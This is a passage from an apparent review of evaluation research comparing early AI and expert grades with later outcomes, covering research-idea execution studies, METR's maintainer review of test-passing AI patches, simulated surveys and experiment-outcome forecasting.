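The teams' records suggest why timing might matter. Early teams had about 20 ideas when it was time to choose, and cut them to about three proposals. Late teams had only about four ideas at that point. They then used the assistant to look for more, and some of its text went into their submissions without the rest of the team discussing it. Late teams also submitted somewhat more proposals, and for each extra proposal in a submission, the experts' average rating fell by 0.18 points and the AI graders' by 0.06. But the number of proposals, the share of AI-written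 text and the quality of the writing together explain only about a third of the disagreement between the two panels, and most of it came from the panels judging the same proposals differently.

### Which panel to believe

The AI graders were much more consistent, with a panel reliability of 0.91 compared with 0.44 for the experts. Part of this gap comes from the number of graders, since ten experts as consistent as these four would have reached about 0.66. More importantly, the AI graders may share a blind spot, which their high reliability wouldn't reveal.

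The experts' low reliability is also less of a problem here than it may seem. The teams were randomly assigned to their conditions, and the experts didn't know which team was in which condition. Random errors in their ratings would therefore make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. The early teams' advantage remained when the researchers left out any one of the four experts.

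That makes the experts' result more believable but not certain. It is statistically significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers chose in advance (p = 0.048), but not under two stricter ones (p = 0.086 and 0.107). The evidence that the two panels disagree is stronger (p = 0.003) than the evidence that timing matters.

The answer also depends on what the proposals are for. Early teams had better proposals on average, and their best proposal was probably slightly better too. But late teams had a higher total rating across all their proposals, though the difference was not statistically significant. A company that plans to build one product and a company that wants a long list of ideas could therefore reach different conclusions from the same ratings, and no panel of graders can settle which conclusion is right for them.

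On balance, the experts are the better guide to the quality of these proposals, because the task was to produce something people would find creative and useful. But either panel could have had a systematic bias. The experts may have marked down good proposals because they came in a long list, and the AI graders may have given too much credit for polished text.

Three further tests could help decide between these explanations:

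- **Show each proposal on its own.** New experts and AI graders would rate the proposals in random order, without knowing how many each team had submitted. If the early teams' advantage disappeared from the experts' ratings, the length of the lists probably caused it.
- **Plant a difference in quality.** Researchers would rewrite 100 proposals so that each fits its brief less well, keeping the length and style the same. Each panel would then choose the better version in every pair. A panel that can't see the difference will pick the original about 50 times and rarely more than 60. If the experts picked it 80 times and the AI graders 52, the AI graders' scores for appropriateness would deserve little weight.
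- **Find out what people would buy.** Potential customers could put down a small deposit for the products they want. This measures demand, which isn't the same as creativity, but neither panel's opinion affects the result.

The second test is probably the best place to start, because it needs no new products or customers and can expose a blind spot in either panel. Someone would have to make sure the rewritten proposals are worse, for example by removing a function the brief explicitly asks for.

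## What happened when the outcomes came in

Several recent studies compared early grades with evidence that arrived later. Sometimes this evidence was the truth, such as a measured test score or real people's answers to a survey. In other cases it was a second grade from people who knew more than the original graders. A second grade is usually better, but it can also be wrong.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

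Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that experts had already graded. The ideas all proposed new ways to prompt language models. People had written 19 of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with each idea.

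| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones. Afterward, the AI ideas' effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score stayed near 4.8. On the later review form, a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means about the same performance as existing methods.

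The human ideas' scores help rule out stricter reviewing by the second group as the only reason the AI ideas' scores fell. The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points, so stricter reviewing may explain part of the AI ideas' two-point drop on that measure. It can't explain the AI ideas' drop in effectiveness, where the human ideas' score hardly changed. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures.

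The study shows that the AI ideas' early advantage disappeared, but it gives much less evidence that the human ideas were better in the end. The human ideas finished 0.66 points ahead on effectiveness, but this difference isn't significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.27), and neither are the differences on the other three measures. The effectiveness gap is significant if all 181 reviews count separately, but counting each idea once is the sounder test because the four or five reviews of each paper all reflect the same strengths and weaknesses.

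The early scores were also poor at identifying the best ideas within each group. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.5, so early grades may still be of some use.

### What reviewers could see only afterward

Results were the main thing the first reviewers lacked. Some graded an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that an idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had performed, and their scores often depended heavily on it. For example, a reviewer gave one AI idea a low overall score because it did not do much better than a simple prompt asking for empathy.

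Running the experiments also exposed weaknesses that the first reviewers had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons with established methods, unusual measures of success and heavy computing requirements. These problems existed in the proposals but were easier to notice in a finished paper.

Some AI ideas also included plans that were too expensive to carry out. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and this plan had impressed an early reviewer. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI grader instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the main findings.

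The later scores are better informed, but they can still be wrong. Reviewers still had to decide how much an improvement mattered, and a good idea could fail because someone tested it badly. Researchers working on human ideas spent an average of 113 hours, compared with 94 for those working on AI ideas, and the extra time may have helped the human ideas. However, reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and for following the original plan.

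Human experts gave the early grades in this study. An AI grader that agreed with them perfectly would have passed any test based on agreement with people, but it would also have overrated the AI ideas.

### Code that passed the tests

A March 2026 METR study of AI-written code compares automated tests with maintainers' decisions. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, and the maintainers work on three projects that account for 95 of those tasks. Of the 296 AI patches they reviewed, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether an AI or a person had written each patch.

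The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so METR divides each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the share of the agents' attempts that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

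This adjustment is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a true-positive rate of 68% and a false-positive rate of zero. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept bad patches. If they accepted 5% of bad patches, the corrected rate would be 28% instead of 33%. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points.

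When the tests were wrong, they had mostly passed patches that maintainers then rejected. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a patch worth merging for only one of those tasks. Some of the patches that passed the tests but not the review were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the original problem.

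A maintainer's review is a better-informed grade than a test result, but the maintainers' decisions here were hypothetical, and nobody observed how the code performed in use. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks their projects normally run.

The results may not apply to current AI agents, because the newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are more than a year old. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The gap between the tests and the maintainers appeared to grow by about ten points a year, but the evidence for this was weak and depended on which models METR included.

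### Simulated survey answers

Researchers sometimes use language models to estimate how people would answer a survey. The later evidence here is close to the truth, since real answers differ from the population's views only through sampling and other survey errors. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models answer 60 questions as if they were random people from each of 12 countries, then compared the results with existing surveys. The study tests whether disagreement within a panel of models is a good warning of error, although the models weren't grading anything.

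All six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, and nobody can detect this part from how much the models disagree. But about 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, and that portion cancels out when someone compares two countries. If the models overestimate support by 20 points in both Kenya and Japan, they will still get the difference right.

Disagreement was a better warning of error in comparisons between countries than in estimates about a single country. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than ten percentage points. Wrong comparisons had more disagreement than correct ones 87% of the time. For single-country estimates, the figure was 71%, and guessing would give 50%.

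Even for comparisons, agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Of the comparisons that the survey data could settle, 63.7% were wrong. After excluding the fifth of all comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% were still wrong.

Human answers were more useful. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. The correction moved every model's estimate by the same amount, so the models disagreed as much as before. This matches Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal an error that every grader shares.

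For AI graders, this suggests that a comparison between two systems may be more reliable than either system's score, but only if the grader is equally biased toward both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system raises the true share of good outputs by two points, to 65%. The grader's ordinary errors shrink the measured gain to 1.7 points. If the grader also passes good outputs from the new version three percentage points less often than those from the old one, the measured gain falls by another 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 points, and the new version appears 0.25 points worse.

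### Predicting which research idea will work

An evaluator can ask a grader to predict a measurable result rather than judge whether an idea is good. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published AI papers, removed the results, and asked a model to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. The measured results show which idea did better on those benchmarks, but that idea may not be better elsewhere.

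Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before this training. At least one idea in each newer pair had appeared after the model's original training data ended.

For a human baseline, 25 experts judged 45 of the pairs, five to a pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%). Picking the most accurate expert on each topic would have raised the human score to 60%, but nobody could have known in advance who that would be. The model's lead is encouraging but amounts to only seven pairs, and the experts spent an average of just nine minutes on each judgment.

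The scoring rule made the test harder for the model than for the experts. The model saw each pair in both orders, and Wen and colleagues counted its answer as wrong if it changed with the order. A model guessing separately each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. The experts judged each pair once, so they would have scored 50% by guessing.

Publication may also affect the results, because published papers mostly describe ideas that worked. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the model on unpublished work, using 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea. The model was right on 21 comparisons, or 63.6%, but with so few, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new idea won. If it lost in 21 of the 33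 comparisons, always choosing the existing method would have scored just as well.

### Newer predictions of experimental results

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to make similar predictions. It was right on 77.1% of pairs from language-processing benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the highest score of any version was 67.5%, well below the 77% that the trained GPT-4.1 had achieved. On newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, no version exceeded 50%. That is better than the 25% expected from random guesses, but it shows that accuracy in one field doesn't guarantee accuracy in another.

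In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested current models by running new experiments. They collected 288 AI-written ideas for changing a machine-learning program, had five models predict the score after each change, and compared the predictions with the measured results for 269 of the ideas. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions were the best. They accounted for 49% of the variation in the results and were right about whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Kimi K3's were the worst, at 13% and 69%.

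These figures may overstate how well the models would do in practice. Half of the prompts asked for an idea that would make the program worse, and it may be easier to tell such an idea from a good one than to tell two serious attempts at improvement apart. Accuracy also varied by task, with Opus 5.5 accounting for 94% of the variation on one task and only 39% on another. The study has no human baseline.

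Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a program's score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. This is normal for any uncertain forecaster. For example, someone who knows nothing about the ideas should predict the average change for all of them, and will therefore underestimate every large improvement.

A user needs to know the reverse, which is how much improvement to expect after a given prediction. Dividing the share of variation that the predictions account for (0.49) by the slope of the line relating predicted changes to actual ones (0.61) gives about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the average improvement was about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure, its predictions slightly overstated the changes.

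Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models overrate their own ideas, a bias that would make them a poor choice for selecting those ideas. On average, models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, well within the margin of error.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how accurate such predictions could be. They had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, then repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied by chance. No forecaster can predict that variation, so the lowest possible average error is at least 0.21 on their scale. A simple forecast that repeats the previous experiment's score has an average error of 0.61, and the models' error is about halfway between the two.

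The same study compares AI models with people at choosing experiments, but not at predicting their scores. Researchers and models each had 40 hours on a powerful processor to solve a machine-learning problem. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this way.

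Access to earlier results can improve predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models lessons from past experiments and asked them to rank untried changes in the same research setting. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose by 0.27. The lessons could help more than switching to another model or asking for more reasoning.

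*A/B Agent* (2026) reports that an AI grader's scores for business strategies tracked what happened when the strategies were tested. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the results of online A/B tests, which show two versions of something to different users at random and compare the results. Strategies that helped scored higher than those that hurt 87% of the time.

### Grading investment reasoning before the returns

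Chang and colleagues designed ValueBlindBench to decide which claims about AI graders' scores are safe to publish before investment returns are known. Four AI agents made 1,000 trading decisions based on short stretches of cryptocurrency prices and explained each one. Three AI graders scored the explanations on six criteria, and the scores averaged 4.35 out of 5.

The protocol sets minimum levels of agreement and also checks whether the ranking changes when one grader is removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first every time, even without Claude as a grader. The other three agents were within 0.03 points of one another, and their order depended on the grader. The protocol therefore allows a qualified claim that Claude's explanations scored best, but no claim about the order of the other three.

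The protocol also uses planted explanations, which exposed a more serious problem. Fifty long, confident and wrong explanations averaged 1.44 points, so length and confidence didn't fool the graders. But 50 short, correct explanations averaged only 1.54. The graders barely distinguished the two sets, even though their overall agreement was well above the minimum for publication.

Chang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a penalty for explanations shorter than about 60 words, but their other results don't fit this. About 84% of Gemini's ordinary explanations were also that short, and none of Qwen's were, yet the two agents' average scores differed by only 0.02 points. If short explanations always lost 2.8 points, Gemini would have scored more than two points below Qwen. The planted explanations also contained no hedging, which could have lowered their scores for handling uncertainty.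 But that is only one of six equally weighted criteria, so it could have reduced the average by at most about 0.7 points, which leaves most of the drop unexplained.

The agreement gate can stop someone from publishing a ranking that depends on one grader's taste, or a score for a criterion that graders interpret differently. It can't show that explanations with higher scores lead to better investments, because the study doesn't compare the scores with returns. It also can't detect mistakes that all the graders share, though the planted explanations can reveal some of them.

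Researchers could begin checking the scores, because the prices that followed these decisions are already available. With 1,000 independent decisions, a true correlation of 0.1 between scores and returns would be about three standard errors from zero. Decisions from the same market period are not independent, so a reliable test would need more than 1,000. Short-term returns are also a poor guide to whether an agent can invest well over several years.

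### Designs that allow an early grade to be scored later

An early grade has to be specific enough for a later outcome to prove it wrong. "Promising" is too vague, but "a 70% chance of beating the existing method on these three benchmarks" can be scored. The evaluator also has to store the grade and decide how to measure success before the outcome is known. Forecasts already work this way. Anyone can save an AI model's answers to Paleka and colleagues' questions about 2028, along with its consistency scores, and check both against the outcomes when the questions resolve.

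*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) applies this design to A/B tests of web pages. Its researchers fixed their hypotheses, decision rules and prediction files in advance. They also explain that a grader's accuracy needs a simple baseline because public collections of A/B tests mostly feature changes that succeeded. A grader that always prefers the changed page will be right about 75% to 85% of the time on these collections without helping anyone choose. The researchers reported that their final test on new data was inconclusive.

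Outcomes for low-scoring work are just as important, because without them we can't tell which successes a grader missed. Si and colleagues got these outcomes by assigning ideas at random, and Bansal and colleagues by trying every idea. But when the NeurIPS organizers compared reviewers' scores with later citations, the only rejected papers they could include were those that had been published elsewhere.

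Testing every idea is becoming more practical in AI research because models can run many of the experiments themselves. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), three models each proposed 50 ideas and tried to carry them out, and a large share of the attempts produced a valid result. A failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean the idea was bad, so it helps to have a second model carry out some of the same ideas. Bansal and colleagues did this with 66 ideas, and the two versions gave nearly the same result for 58 of them.

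Evaluators should also measure how noisy the outcome is. Jaffe and Sherburn did so by repeating experiments, and METR by including human patches in its review. Finally, the test needs enough outcomes. If a grader picks the better of two ideas 64% of the time, an evaluator needs about 100 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the grader does better than guessing.
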